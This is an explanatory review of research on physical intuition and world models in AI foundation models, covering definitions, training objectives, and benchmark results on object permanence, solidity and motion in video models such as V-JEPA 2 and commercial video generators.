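# Physical intuition and world models in current AI foundation models

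## What do "physical intuition" and "world model" mean for an AI system?

Psychologists use the term "intuitive physics" for the fast, non-mathematical expectations people have about how everyday objects behave. Someone who sees a cup sliding towards the edge of a table reaches out to catch it without calculating anything. Artificial intelligence researchers use the same term, or "physical intuition", when they ask whether a machine has comparable expectations. They mostly ask this about foundation models, which are large neural networks that developers train once on a broad collection of data and then adapt to many tasks. The best known work with text, but laboratories now also train them on images, video and recordings of robots. A "world model" is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, ideally in response to an action. It is one possible source of physical intuition, though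 researchers disagree about what counts as a world model.

### What intuitive physics covers

Tests of AI models often check five expectations about the physical world. Mass governs how an object responds to force, so a kick that sends an empty bucket skidding hardly moves a bucket of wet sand. Support is the contact that keeps an object from falling, so a book pushed past the edge of a shelf should drop. Solidity means that two objects cannot occupy the same space, which is why a ball thrown at a wall bounces back. Object permanence means that an object continues to exist while hidden, like keys in a closed drawer. Spatial consistency applies to the whole scene, so a person who walks round a sofa and returns should find the window in the same place and the same size.

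Several of the tests began with infants, who cannot answer questions but tend to look longer at events that surprise them. Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment* describes a simple version. An adult shows a child a glass of water on a desk, hides it behind a board, and then moves the board through the space where the glass should be. Many six-month-olds are surprised, and by the age of one almost all children understand that the hidden glass is still there. Psychologists call this method violation of expectation. AI researchers adapted it by comparing a model's prediction error on two matched videos, one physically possible and one impossible.

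*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) traces permanence to a 1991 infant study by Baillargeon and DeVos, solidity to 1992 work by Spelke and colleagues, and support to 1990 experiments by Baillargeon and Hanko-Summers. The paper's list of properties omits mass and spatial consistency. Mass would be hard to test with matched videos because a picture of an object at rest often doesn't show how heavy it is.

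A model's grasp of "heavy" is grounded if it is tied to measurable facts, such as kilograms or the force needed to lift something, rather than only to words or appearance. Zhu Jun, a Tsinghua University researcher who founded the video-model company Shengshu, argues in Science and Technology Daily's *世界模型* (2026) that language models learn mainly from associations in text and so lack a sense of heavy and light, or soft and hard, rooted in physical interaction. Zhu has a commercial interest in this claim because his company sells an alternative to language models, but the claim is specific enough to test.

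### From a model in the head to rival definitions

The British psychologist Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that thought works by running a "small-scale model" of reality. An organism whose model includes its own possible actions can try out alternatives and pick the best before anything happens. Craik's favourite comparison was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations to track the water level. A model in this sense has to share the structure of the process it imitates but "need not resemble the real object pictorially", a distinction central to much of the present argument about video models.

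Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, gave the idea a working form in deep learning. Their system, which learned to drive in a simple car-racing game, had three parts:

- a vision network that compressed each frame into 32 numbers, trained by reconstructing the frame from those numbers;
- a memory network that predicted the next set of numbers from the current set, the action taken and a running summary of the past;
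- a tiny controller, with 867 adjustable parameters, that chose the steering, acceleration and braking.

The vision and memory networks learned from 10,000 runs of random driving and never received the game's score. With only the compressed current frame as input, the controller averaged 632 points and wobbled through corners. Giving it the memory network's internal state as well raised the average to 906, just over the 900 that counts as solving the game. For a second game, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside a version generated by the world model, which they called a dream, and then transferred the controller to the real game.

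Their system took actions as input, but many systems now called world models do not. A later survey also titled *World Models* (2026) found no universally accepted definition, and noted that the term now covers photorealistic video generators with no explicit notion of action. Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who left Meta to start AMI Labs, uses the term in the narrower sense. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), he describes a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". By that definition, a system that generates video from a prompt but accepts no actions is not a world model.

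Fei-Fei Li and colleagues at the company World Labs take a more inclusive view in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (June 2026). They start from a loop familiar in reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, the action changes the state of the world (every object, position and velocity), and the agent receives only a partial observation of that state before it acts again. They sort systems by which part of this loop each one outputs. Renderers, such as Google's interactive Genie 3, output observations, meaning pixels for people to look at. Simulators output state, such as geometry that a physics engine can compute on. Planners, such as robot policies, output actions.

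The scheme is useful for sorting products, but the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) points out in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* that it classifies outputs and leaves open what the internal model is, since one internal model could in principle produce all three. World Labs grants much of this and describes the categories as projections of a single underlying understanding. Counting planners as world models is also open to question. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), published in April, before the World Labs essay, distinguishes a world model, which describes how states evolve, from a planner, which chooses actions to meet an objective. It argues that treating them as one makes it hard to see where a failure began. When a robot drops a carton, it may have predicted the outcome wrongly, or predicted it correctly and chosen a poor action. This is a good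 reason to separate prediction from planning when testing physical understanding.

### What goes in, what comes out and what training rewards

Most of the evidence on physical understanding comes from five families of models. They differ in their inputs and outputs, and most of all in the error that training reduces.

| Family | Input | Output | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video generator | Text, an image or earlier frames | Video | Recovering real video from noise, or predicting its next token |
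| Latent predictor | Video with parts hidden | An internal representation of the hidden parts | Closeness to the representation of the real hidden parts |
| Vision-language model (VLM) | Images or video, and text | Text | Predicting the next piece of text |
| Vision-language-action model (VLA) | Camera images, an instruction, often the robot's joint positions | Motor commands | Matching recorded robot actions |
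| World action model (WAM) | Much the same as a VLA | Future observations and motor commands | Matching the recorded future as well as the actions |

The simplest way to train a model on video is to hide some frames and penalise the difference between the predicted pixels $\hat{x}$ and the real ones $x$:

$$L_{\text{pixel}} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2$$

A model trained to minimize squared error tends to blur uncertain futures. If a ball might bounce left or right, the safest prediction is an average of the two. Modern video generators avoid this by starting from noise. In flow matching, training mixes a real clip $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to give $x_\tau = (1-\tau)\epsilon + \tau x$, where $\tau$ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the clean clip), and the network learns the direction that leads from the noise to the clip. To generate a video, the model starts with fresh noise and follows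 that direction in small steps, so different noise can lead to different, equally sharp futures. Denoising diffusion is similar, and its network learns to remove noise a little at a time. Other generators cut video into discrete tokens and predict them one after another, much as a language model predicts words. Many generators work on a compressed version of the video and decode it into pixels at the end, but the compression is usually trained to reconstruct the video, so the target is still appearance. None of these objectives includes an explicit term for weight or force, so a generator learns physics only as far as physics helps it match real footage.

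Latent predictors change the target. V-JEPA, the Meta model that Garrido and colleagues studied, has an encoder $f$ that turns the visible part of a video into an internal representation, and a predictor $p$ that estimates the representation of the hidden part. In simplified form the loss is

$$L_{\text{latent}} = \lVert p(f(v_{\text{visible}})) - \bar{f}(v_{\text{hidden}}) \rVert_1$$

where the bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences, and $\bar{f}$ is a second encoder whose weights trail behind those of $f$ as a moving average. The lag helps to block a cheat: if both encoders gave the same numbers for every video, the error would be zero and the model would have learned nothing. The attraction of the method is that the representation can drop details nobody could predict, such as the flutter of leaves beside a road, and keep the cars. LeCun argues that reconstructing pixels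 wastes capacity on exactly that sort of detail. The Shanghai AI Laboratory team agrees that perfect pixels are the wrong goal, but adds that reconstruction is a good way to find out what a compressed representation has lost. The worry is a fair one, because a slight sag in a cardboard box may look like clutter and still be the best visible clue to its weight.

A latent predictor trained only on video has no actions in it either. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) describes adding them to the successor model in a separate stage. After the model had trained on more than a million hours of video, Meta trained the predictor on 62 hours of robot recordings and the robot's control commands. The predictor took account of what a robot was about to do only after that stage, and LeCun's definition requires this ability.

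VLMs learn about physics less directly. They learn to produce text about images and video, and their usual training never requires them to predict the next frame. Kadam and Parsa (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Models* that a VLA starts from a pretrained VLM and is trained further to output a short run of future motor commands. RT-2, the first VLA, wrote its actions as text tokens. Most VLAs take in only the current moment, which looks like a handicap for judging a property such as weight, because weight shows itself over time as an object is pushed or lifted. *Foresight Without Seeing* (2026) also points out that predicting actions does not by itself explicitly require a model to learn how its surroundings evolve.

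WAMs are an attempt to fill that gap. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai et al., 2026) distinguishes two designs. Some WAMs generate the future and the actions together. Others first predict what success would look like, then infer the actions that would lead there, a step known as inverse dynamics. The predicted future need not be a picture. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026), for example, trains one model jointly on the next latent state and on actions. Kadam and Parsa call VLAs "understanding-first" and WAMs "dynamics-first". The trade-off is that VLAs are better at following instructions, while WAMs have had more training in how scenes change.

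### Detecting, predicting and acting

These models produce such different outputs that they cannot all be given the same test. Each test measures one of three abilities: detecting that an event breaks the rules of physics, predicting what happens next, or acting on a physical property.

A video shows a person lifting two milk cartons that look identical, one full and one empty. The full one takes visible effort to lift. To test detection, a researcher adds an ending in which the same light tap sends the full carton flying and leaves the empty one in place, then compares the model's response with its response to an ordinary ending. The model only has to register the first ending as stranger. Prediction requires more, because the video stops at the tap and the model has to show roughly how far each carton slides. Without the earlier footage, no model could know which carton was full, and a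 good prediction would be a range of outcomes. To test action, a robot has to pick up the cartons, gripping the full one firmly enough to hold it and the empty one gently enough not to crush it.

A system could manage one of these and fail the others. A model might flag the flying carton as odd but be unable to estimate any distance. A video generator could draw a convincing lift of either carton without representing weight, since a slow, steady lift looks right for both. A robot with a force sensor could carry both safely by tightening its grip whenever the sensor registers slipping, yet it might be useless at judging a video.

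Real systems can also do fairly well on a robot task and very poorly at detecting impossible events. Meta reported that robots planning with V-JEPA 2 picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new settings with success rates of 65% to 80%. In the same announcement, it reported that current video models scored at or near chance on IntPhys 2, a test of telling possible events from impossible ones on which people are almost perfect. Quanta Magazine reported that V-JEPA 2 itself scored only slightly above chance. This contrast does not prove that acting is easier than detecting, because the two tasks make different demands and Quentin Garrido of Meta partly blamed the model's memory, which covers only a few seconds of video.

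The link between predicting and acting can also fail inside a single network. Some WAMs learn to predict the future during training but skip that step when they run, on the assumption that the part that produces actions will use what the rest of the network has learned. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) reports that it uses this information only weakly, and adds layers to convert the predictions into a form the action part can use. Without such a link, a robot's network could contain a decent forecast of how the full carton will pull on the gripper, and the gripper could still close too loosely.

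## Do video models expect hidden objects to persist and solid objects to stay solid?

Most tests of permanence and solidity in video models use violation of expectation, a method psychologists developed for infants. Meta's V-JEPA picked out the impossible clip 98% of the time on one benchmark but did little better than chance on its successor. Later experiments suggest that the high score overstated what the model had learned. Prediction error rises for many reasons besides impossible events, and a model can score well on the older benchmark while losing track of a hidden object almost at once.

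### How prediction error becomes a score

The test uses two clips that are identical except for one event. In both, a ball rolls behind a screen. When the screen drops, one clip shows the ball and the other shows bare floor. The model receives each clip in short overlapping windows. In each window, it uses the first few frames to predict the rest, and the tester measures how far the prediction is from what the clip then shows. This distance is called surprise. For V-JEPA, it is the same error the model learned to reduce in training, except that the part of the video hidden from the model is now the end of the window.

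On the IntPhys benchmark, Garrido and colleagues used 16-frame windows, about two seconds of video, and started a new window every two frames. They averaged over all windows to get one number per clip, and counted the clip with the higher number in each pair as the model's pick for the impossible one. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which that pick is right, so guessing scores 50%.

The clips have to come in pairs because a model's surprise, or prediction error, differs only slightly between possible and impossible events. On the permanence clips in IntPhys, V-JEPA's average surprise was 0.57 for impossible events and 0.56 for possible ones, and it varied more than that from scene to scene. A busy scene that obeys physics can easily produce more surprise than a plain scene in which something impossible happens. Comparing two versions of the same scene cancels most of this variation.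 People can tell whether a single video looks wrong without a second version to compare it with.

Even matched clips can differ in ways that have nothing to do with physics. On one set of clips about support, untrained networks with random weights picked the impossible clip 58% of the time. The score of an untrained network is therefore a safer baseline than 50%.

### V-JEPA's strong first results

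In February 2025, Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on three benchmarks. IntPhys has about 360 simulated videos covering permanence, continuity of motion and constancy of shape. GRASP has about 4,000 simulated videos covering more properties, including support, solidity and collisions. InfLevel-lab has about 4,000 videos of real objects. V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab.

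They ran the same test on VideoMAEv2, which predicts missing pixels. They also showed pairs of clips to two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and asked in words which clip was impossible. All three models scored only slightly above untrained networks. Some of Gemini's errors came from the 10% to 15% of cases in which it answered that both clips were plausible or gave no usable pick.

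V-JEPA did well on some physical concepts but poorly on others, including solidity. On GRASP, a smaller version of the model scored 98% on support, against 58% for untrained networks, and 71% on permanence, against 54%. It showed no significant gain over untrained networks on solidity, collisions or colour constancy. V-JEPA also showed no significant gain on solidity in InfLevel-lab, but that test was hardly fair. Its clips only make sense after an introductory shot of the objects, and V-JEPA's window is too short to include it.

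A version of V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of instructional videos, which the paper rounds to a week, scored above 70% on every IntPhys property. Garrido and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that a system needs built-in "core knowledge" of objects, which some psychologists attribute to infants. However, the training run repeated the same footage until the model had processed the equivalent of 30 years of video. The experiment therefore shows that the model needed little variety in its footage, but leaves open how much training it needed.

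The scores are also best cases, because the team reports choosing, for each property, the number of context frames that gave the highest accuracy. It also reports that fixing the context at two frames lowered V-JEPA's accuracy only slightly. *Time-JEPA* (2026), which adds physical time series to the training of a V-JEPA model, found a much larger drop. With two context frames throughout, the original V-JEPA averaged 50.7% over eight GRASP properties and scored 56.5% on permanence. The two papers may have used different versions of the model, and nobody has explained the discrepancy. The Time-JEPA model reached 57.8% overall and 70.1% on permanence, but further training on video alone was enough to raise permanence to 65.9%.

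### IntPhys 2 and the drop to near chance

By mid-2025, the original IntPhys was too easy to distinguish the best predictors from one another. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) replaced its plain scenes with 1,416 photorealistic videos made in the Unreal game engine. The new benchmark's four principles are permanence, solidity, immutability (objects keep their shape and structure) and spatio-temporal continuity (objects move along unbroken paths).

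Something blocks the view in every scene. Sometimes it is an obstacle, and sometimes the camera turns away and back, as a person might.

Each scene comes in four versions, which is the main protection against shortcuts. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. Two versions have a brick in the way and two do not, and in each pair the ball changes course in one version and rolls straight on in the other. Rolling straight on is normal without the brick and impossible with it, and the reverse is true of changing course. A model that simply produces more error whenever a ball changes course will get the pair without the brick right and the pair with the brick wrong, and score 50%.

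| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o | not reported | 53.2% |
| Qwen-VL 2.5 | not reported | 49.1% |
| People | not reported | 92.4% |

If anything, the comparison favours the predictive models, because the models compared paired clips while people judged videos one at a time. The vision-language models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. In October 2026, *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reported newer scores for V-JEPA 2 of 52.8% to 54.0%, depending on the number of context frames. In November, *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?* (Hristov, Slavov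 and Vasilev, 2026) reported results from a linear probe trained on V-JEPA 2's internal representations, instead of using prediction error. The probe correctly separated possible from impossible clips about 58% of the time.

The table also weakens Garrido and colleagues' earlier conclusion that predicting in an abstract representation space was key to V-JEPA's success. The only pixel predictor they tested was VideoMAEv2. Nvidia's Cosmos, which predicts compressed video tokens designed to reconstruct appearance, scored 85% on IntPhys.

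Bordes and colleagues attribute the fall in scores partly to the predictors' short memory, since objects in IntPhys 2 stay hidden for longer. Complicated scenery is unlikely to be the main cause, because V-JEPA 2 scored 54% even on the easy subset, which has simple surroundings and brightly coloured shapes.

### A likelihood test for video generators

Surprise is harder to measure in text-to-video models, because many of them have no built-in way to continue a given clip. *LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) uses the denoising process instead. It adds the same random noise to a possible and an impossible clip and measures how accurately the model identifies the noise in each. A smaller error roughly means that the model assigns the clip a higher probability. The score is the share of pairs in which the error for the impossible clip is no larger than the error for the possible one.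 A lower score is better, and chance is 50%.

The test covered 12 open models and 12 kinds of simulated scene, including colliding balls, draped cloth, running water and moving shadows. The best model, Hunyuan T2V, had an average error of 43.6%. The worst, AnimateDiff, had 60.8%, so it usually favoured the impossible clip. Error varied widely by scene. Hunyuan's was 25% for a block sliding down a slope but 77% for cloth waving in the wind. On the original IntPhys, Hunyuan's error was 30.5%, or about 70% accuracy, while the other models ranged from 43.6% to 51.1%.

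Yuan and colleagues suggest that models can score worse than chance because an impossible event is sometimes easier to model than a possible one. A flag that freezes in mid-air, for example, breaks the rules of physics, but the model doesn't have to predict how the cloth ripples. Models with lower error also tended to produce videos that raters found more physically consistent, though the correlation was moderate (0.44). The test only works on models whose internal error is accessible, which excludes most commercial generators.

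### Prediction error also responds to harmless changes

A high score on matched clips might have little to do with physics if easy events lower the error and hard ones raise it. A teleporting object, for instance, breaks the rules of physics but also makes a jump that is rare in ordinary footage. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, a poster at the Vision Sciences Society meeting in May, tried to determine whether scores reflect physics or how easy the events are to predict. They took videos from GRASP and IntPhys and flipped them left to right, flipped them upside down, or played them backwards. All three changes preserve the statistics of motion, but they don't all preserve the physics. A ball falling in a video still falls when the video is flipped left to right, but it falls upwards when the video is flipped upside down.

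On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise rose for upside-down and reversed videos but not for mirror images, as it should for a model that grasps gravity. On IntPhys, where V-JEPA had scored 98%, the result was the opposite, with surprise rising only for mirror images. Unfamiliarity with mirrored footage probably does not explain this, because Garrido and colleagues' training recipe included mirrored clips, though the poster's abstract does not specify which version of V-JEPA it tested. The abstract also gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

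Hristov and colleagues built a cleaner test of solidity and support. They rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting the ball then stopped at platform height or kept falling, which gives two possible and two impossible events:

| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible: it passes through the platform |
| Opening | Impossible: nothing holds it up | Possible |

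The largest version of V-JEPA 2 had higher average error when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. This was the right pattern over the opening, where the ball should keep falling, but the wrong one over the platform, where a ball passing through solid matter produced less error than one landing normally. With a single cut-off for calling a clip impossible, accuracy was 81% over the opening and 27% over the platform. A benchmark that included only the opening would have missed the failure over the platform.

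These were simple scenes from one simulator, but other checks support the same conclusion. Hristov and colleagues tested a smaller version of V-JEPA 2 and found that repeating one frame throughout a clip could raise the model's error above its error on the original moving video, while changing the colours throughout could lower it. Xie and Alanwar used real magic tricks, which appear to show impossible events. They compared V-JEPA 2's error with the moments that human viewers had rated as surprising, and found that the error followed the amount of motion on screen.

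None of this proves that V-JEPA 2 lacks physical information. For example, its surprise score depends on which part of the network supplies the representation, and *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) got the best results from the middle layers. Examining the prediction itself helps show whether a model keeps track of a hidden object.

### What V-JEPA 2 predicts for a hidden ball

Xie and Alanwar call their method a belief probe, though "belief" here only means which of two outcomes a prediction is closer to. It works in four steps:

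1. They render a ball moving across a textured background. At a set moment the clip splits into two worlds. In one the ball keeps moving, and in the other it vanishes. The worlds are identical except in the strip where the ball would travel.
2. From that moment on, they withhold the strip from the model. No screen appears in the picture, because the encoder simply never receives that region.
3. The predictor fills in a representation of the missing strip, using everything the encoder did receive.
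4. They give the encoder each complete world in turn, and check which of the two resulting representations the prediction is closer to.

They repeated this in 60 scenes and took a reading every two frames, or every 0.27 seconds. The score is the share of scenes in which the prediction was closer to the world with the ball. As a control, they ran the same test on scenes that had never contained a ball.

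The ViT-H version of V-JEPA 2 scored 0.92 in the first reading after the ball disappeared from view and 0.00 in the next, 0.27 seconds later. The control scored 0.30 and then 0.00, so by the second reading the result was the same as if there had never been a ball. The smaller ViT-L fell from 0.58 to 0.00, and the larger ViT-g from 0.98 to 0.17. ViT-H did somewhat better when the ball had stopped moving before it went out of view. From about half a second on, its prediction was closer to the ball being present than absent in 41% of scenes on average. That is still poor, since copying the last visible frame would have scored 97% to 98%.

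The problem lay in the predictor, not the encoder. A simple linear probe on the encoder's output detected a visible ball with an accuracy of 1.00, even when the ball's radius was only four pixels. That test measures perception, but a second test came closer to measuring memory. A box closed over the ball and moved away with it, and for the next 3.5 seconds a probe on the encoder's representation of the closed box could still detect whether a ball was inside, with an accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00. The predictor used almost none of this information. When the box opened after half a second, the encoder's probe found a ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes, and after longer delays it found none.

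This result is limited because a faint trace of the ball remained in the predictions. For the whole 3.5 seconds, ViT-H's predictions stayed measurably closer to the world with the ball than the control's did, but not by enough to change which world was nearer. A probe trained on the predictions could also tell almost perfectly whether there had been a ball. The ball was therefore "lost" only in the sense that another system taking the predictions at face value would miss it.

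The main test also differs from V-JEPA 2's training, which hides about 90% of the picture, because it left nearly everything except the strip visible. Xie and Alanwar suspect that the predictor then fills in the strip from what surrounds it at that moment and ignores earlier frames. When they also hid 90% of the remaining picture, ViT-H kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but ViT-L and ViT-g still lost it within 0.3 seconds. All these scenes came from one simple renderer, and they did not test the version of V-JEPA 2 that takes actions as input and plans robot actions.

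Other kinds of predictor had similar gaps. VideoMAE, which reconstructs pixels, kept only the largest ball, and only for about 0.3 seconds in its large version. Cosmos predicts video tokens in sequence, so Xie and Alanwar compared the probabilities it gave to a ball and to an empty space when a box opened. In the control clips, the ball rolled out of the picture just as the box closed. When the box had stayed still for one second, Cosmos favoured the ball more strongly than in the control in 97% of scenes. When the box had moved, this fell to 53%, and after two seconds to 23%.

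The result depends heavily on the choice of control. With a weaker control, a box that had never held a ball, Cosmos appeared to keep track of the ball in the moving box in 90% of scenes. The clips in which the ball left the picture show that recently processing a ball made Cosmos predict one somewhere in the scene, without tying that prediction to the box.

### Why a better benchmark score did not mean permanence

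The missing ability was quick to train, at least in simple scenes. Xie and Alanwar froze the encoder and trained ViT-H's predictor for 3,000 steps on synthetic clips in which a ball could enter a box that later opened. Before training, the predictor placed a ball in the reopened box in at most 17% of the test scenes where one belonged. Afterwards it did so in all of them, after every delay up to 2.93 seconds, and it almost never placed a ball in a box that should have been empty. The perfect score is less impressive because the test scenes came from the same renderer as the training scenes, but the result largely held over natural backgrounds, with scores of 0.85 to 0.97.

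The same training raised ViT-H's accuracy on the original IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%. To check whether the model improved because it had learned object permanence, Xie and Alanwar trained three more predictors on similar scenes without the container exercise, so these models never had to fill in the inside of a reopened box.

| Training for ViT-H's predictor | IntPhys accuracy | Moving ball, hidden for 1.07 s | Ball in a closed box |
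|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 84.2% | 0.03 | 0.00–0.17 |
| Container exercise | 93.3% | not reported | 1.00 |
| Moving objects, no container exercise | 94.3% | 0.88 | 0.00–0.30 |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 0.18 | 0.00–0.30 |
| Objects jump to random places in every frame | 88.7% | 0.58 | 0.00–0.30 |

Predictors trained without the container exercise improved just as much on the benchmark, but they still lost track of a ball inside a box. A predictor trained on motionless scenes gained nearly ten points on IntPhys, although it usually lost track of a moving ball within about a second. Even training on scenes where objects jumped around at random added more than four points. Some of the improvement therefore came from adapting to simple computer graphics. The ranking of the three control models also changed when Xie and Alanwar used a different rule for combining surprise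 scores.

A further experiment found the opposite pattern, in which a model apparently improved at object permanence but got much worse on IntPhys, a benchmark meant to measure it. This time the researchers also trained the encoder, using video of real hands closing around a digitally added coin. The model learned to distinguish a hand that held a coin from one whose coin had been removed before it closed, but the test included only eight events from the main dataset and four from people it had never trained on. Its IntPhys accuracy fell to about 30%, well below chance.

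Xie and Alanwar gave the container-trained predictor the last few frames of a clip, which showed that the strip was empty, but for more than a second its earlier predictions still mostly included the ball. The predictor seems to fill in a ball by default rather than take all the evidence into account. The training also didn't help on IntPhys 2, where accuracy stayed between 51% and 54%.

But the failure does not seem inherent to latent prediction. After another 16,000 steps of training on ordinary video, ViT-L could keep track of a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. This training also updated the encoder and used the same kind of masking as V-JEPA 2's original training. Xie and Alanwar do not know which detail of the training made the difference.

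### When generators have to show what happens next

Another way to test a generator is to have it finish a video. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Object Permanence in World Models* with WROP, a benchmark released in September 2026. They wrote 150 programs that produce animated scenes. In the permanence tasks, objects pass behind something, are covered by a moving screen, or are inside containers. The solidity tasks involve barriers with holes of different sizes, supports that slide away, and collisions. Each model receives the first half of a clip and a text description, and must produce the second half, in which the key event happens.

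Twenty people compared pairs of results from 14 models without knowing which model had made them. Zhang and colleagues turned these choices into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, with an average of 1,500. Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3 tied for first place at 1,724, and Seedance 2.5 came fourth at 1,650. These three use the first half of the clip as a reference and generate the event from scratch. Models that repaint the original clip frame by frame mostly ranked in the middle or near the bottom, partly because a model that repaints existing frames has little opportunity to show what happens after they end.

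An Elo rating measures which videos people prefer, and a preferred video can still be physically wrong. In one task, a ball rolls towards a panel with a hole half as wide as the ball. Wan 3.0 Prime, MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.5 all generated videos in which the ball passed through. Seedance also left a ball hanging in the air for several frames after its support was gone. In a version of the cups game, Seedance correctly rotated three cups on a turntable but then revealed the ball under the wrong cup, at the spot where the ball had started. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 was given a clip of three balls entering a tunnel and produced four. These individual examples show that the errors occur in recent commercial models, but not how often.

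Zhang and colleagues then further trained Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano on 1.5 million clips of such scenes from the 150 programs. The resulting model, PWM-WROP, came third overall with a rating of 1,680, despite producing video only 320 pixels wide. It came first among models that continue a clip from its last frames, ahead of Grok Imagine at 1,457. With that gap, raters would be expected to prefer PWM-WROP about 78% of the time.

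The model did better on permanence than on solidity. Among the permanence families, it ranked first for objects behind a moving screen and third on the other two. Among the solidity families, it ranked second when a support slid away, fifth with barriers and eighth in collisions. The rankings within each family are based on few comparisons, since the whole study had only 361 comparisons between different models.

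It is hard to say how much of this is due to the training, because the study did not test Cosmos3-Nano without it. The test scenes also came from the same 150 programs as the training data, with new colours, lighting and arrangements. PWM-WROP may have learned that hidden objects persist, or only how these particular scenes usually end. Comparing it with the original Cosmos3-Nano, on scenes from programs that neither had trained on, would help settle the question.

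## Do objects in generated videos move as physics requires?

Video generators in late 2026 can usually make a dropped ball fall and a released pendulum swing, but they often get the distances and times wrong, and they tend to make two objects that should behave differently behave too much alike. These errors are hard to measure because a generated clip contains no ruler or clock. Researchers use four main methods, and each misses something that another can detect.

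### Four ways to score one clip

Suppose a prompt asks for a video of two balls dropped at the same moment, one from 1.25 metres and the other from 5 metres, and in the generated clip they land after 1.0 and 1.4 seconds. On Earth, they would land after about 0.5 and 1.0 seconds.

The simplest method is to have people or a vision-language model judge whether the clip looks plausible, as in the benchmarks VideoPhy-2 and PhyWorldBench. This works for almost any subject, but a judge might well pass this clip, because both balls fall and the lower one lands first. A verdict of "implausible" also doesn't show which quantity is wrong, or by how much. Judges also don't agree closely. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, collected ratings of 320 generated videos and found that different people put a pair of videos in the same order, counting shared ties, only 57%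 of the time. A vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, matched the human order 43% of the time. Narrow questions are easier to judge. In *PhysQ2QBench* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol checked specific conditions, such as which of two objects arrives first, and its score exactly matched the reference on 95% of videos.

Physics-IQ compares a generated clip with a film of the real event. This would detect objects that land too late, but it would also penalize a clip in which a ball bounced left when the real one bounced right, even if both bounces were possible.

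Researchers can also estimate a physical constant from the video and compare it with the real value. *WorldBench* (2026) does this for friction coefficients and fluid viscosity. For a falling ball, the constant is gravitational acceleration, $g = 2h/t^2$, where $h$ is the height and $t$ is the fall time. In the example, $g$ is 2.5 metres per second squared for the lower ball and 5.1 for the higher one, while the real value is 9.8. This method is limited because it needs measurements in metres and seconds, but a generated clip provides only pixels and frames.

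The remaining method compares two objects in the same clip, so the unknown scale and speed cancel out. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on this idea in *Principia*. The benchmark would catch the mistake here, because the two balls fall under different gravity, but it would miss an error that both balls share. If they had landed after 1.0 and 2.0 seconds, each would have had a $g$ of 2.5 and the clip would have received a perfect score.

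### What the Physics-IQ audit changed

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, the best-known test that compares generated videos with real footage. It covers 66 experiments with solids, fluids, heat, light and magnets. The researchers filmed each experiment twice from three angles, which gives 396 videos of eight seconds each. An image-to-video model receives the frame at the three-second mark with a text description and generates the next five seconds.

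Three of the four measures compare the moving regions of the generated and real videos. One covers only where something moves, another covers where and when, and the third covers where and how much. The fourth measure compares pixels. Each real experiment was repeated, and the difference between the two runs sets the practical ceiling of 100.

In June 2026, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, published an audit of the benchmark. They made three changes:

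- They rewrote unclear prompts, which affected 69 of the 198 test videos. One prompt described a rubber duck on a table without ruling out other events, and Wan 2.2 generated a hand that reached in and touched it.
- They removed movement unrelated to the experiment from 59 reference videos, such as the turning of the apparatus.
- They scored each video separately. The original formula averaged over the whole dataset first, which gave some experiments more influence than others.

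Rädsch and colleagues state that they refined 57.6% of the samples, but their counts give 108 of 198, or 54.5%, when the 20 videos with both problems are counted once. Either way, the changes affected more than half the benchmark and changed the ranking of the six models compared.

| Model | Original score (rank) | Verified score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 (1) | 32.2 (3) |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 (2) | 34.8 (1) |
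| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 29.7 (3) | 33.4 (2) |
| P-Video | 22.5 (4) | 25.3 (6) |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 (5) | 29.1 (4) |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 (6) | 26.5 (5) |

The new formula alone did not change the ranking, so the change in order came from the prompts and the cleaned footage. Wan 2.2 lost its lead partly because its earlier score included points for matching irrelevant movement.

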